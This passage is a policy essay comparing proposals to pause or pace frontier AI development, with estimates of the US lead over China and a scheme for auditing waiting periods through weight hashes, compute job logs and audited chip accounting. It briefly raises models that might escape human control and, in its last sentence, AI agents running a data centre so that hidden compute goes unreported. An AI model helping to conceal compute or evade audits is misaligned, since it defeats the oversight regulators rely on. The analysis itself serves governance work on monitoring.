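Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, shares some of Amodei's doubts about a pause, since a country that halts may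 have to resume later from a worse position.

China matters less to the choice between these proposals than it might seem. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have fewer new American ideas to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power. On any of these estimates, the United States could keep its lead through a 90-day waiting period, and perhaps a short pause, but not through a five-year stop unless China stopped too.

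The disagreement is about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei seems to think that American companies can reduce the risk enough while staying ahead. Lifland thinks this will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, which is why the AI Futures Project considers an agreement with China so important. Two of its members, Larsen and Dean (2026), estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that their proposal to limit capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's computing power would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect this to be enough and would use the year to put something more durable in place.

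### Checking that a company has waited

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verifying companies' commitments before there is much to verify. Companies rarely make precise claims about risk, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty, because there is a definite answer to whether a company used model N to write training code before 1 April, even if nobody knows how dangerous N is. OpenAI's preferred approach, requiring structured safety documentation before training continues, depends much more on judgement but addresses the danger directly. A law could require both a waiting period and safety documentation.

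An auditor needs to know when a waiting period starts. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a model's weights. The developer would file the hash of each snapshot with an auditor, and for a set number of days afterwards staff could use that snapshot only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might later rise to 90. The auditor would not need to hold the weights, and the developer could not later pass off a different model as the one it had filed.

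Developers might try to avoid the rule by improving a model in steps too small to count as a significant advance. Annawang would therefore compare each snapshot with the last model that completed its wait. If the threshold were three index points and each snapshot gained one, the third would trigger a wait. Training the same model further would not count as using it, because a ban on training would encourage developers to take fewer snapshots for testing. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if a newly repaired model were needed to stop a harmful one.

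The next step is to find out what the model did during the wait. On the website *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, including how long it ran, who started it and which model it used. An auditor could search the log for jobs that used N and check that each was a permitted test.

A log is useful only if it covers all of a company's chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break almost any limit on AI research by using computing power that nobody effectively monitors. Verifying a waiting period therefore requires an audited account of the company's computing power, even though the rule does not limit computing power.

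Dean and Larsen believe that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be good enough to enforce a limit of 15 per cent on research computing, since a cheating company might reach 21 per cent. The same error would matter more under a ban on using a particular model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. Six per cent of that capacity would be 1.2 million, or 120,000 if the estimate is ten times too high.

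Even with a complete log, the auditor would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. If N designs a better monitor for catching dishonest answers, the company can use that monitor to protect the public or to train a more capable N+1. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies exploited them. A rule without these exemptions would be easier to enforce, but would keep the best available model from safety researchers for up to three months. One compromise would exempt only safety research that the company publishes, because its rivals would then share any gain in capabilities.

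Compulsory release is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. The auditor would still have to compare hashes to confirm that the public and internal models have the same weights, and check that the company was not running the internal one with different instructions.

The AI Futures Project describes technology that may help, including secure chips that can attest to what software they have run and mathematical proofs that let a company show it followed a rule without revealing its secrets. For a law that applies only within the United States, it thinks auditors with extensive access and government enforcement would be enough. It also suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough for some rules on computing power if penalties were harsh. Hiding thousands of chips would require many people to keep quiet, unless AI agents ran the data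 centre and started the jobs.
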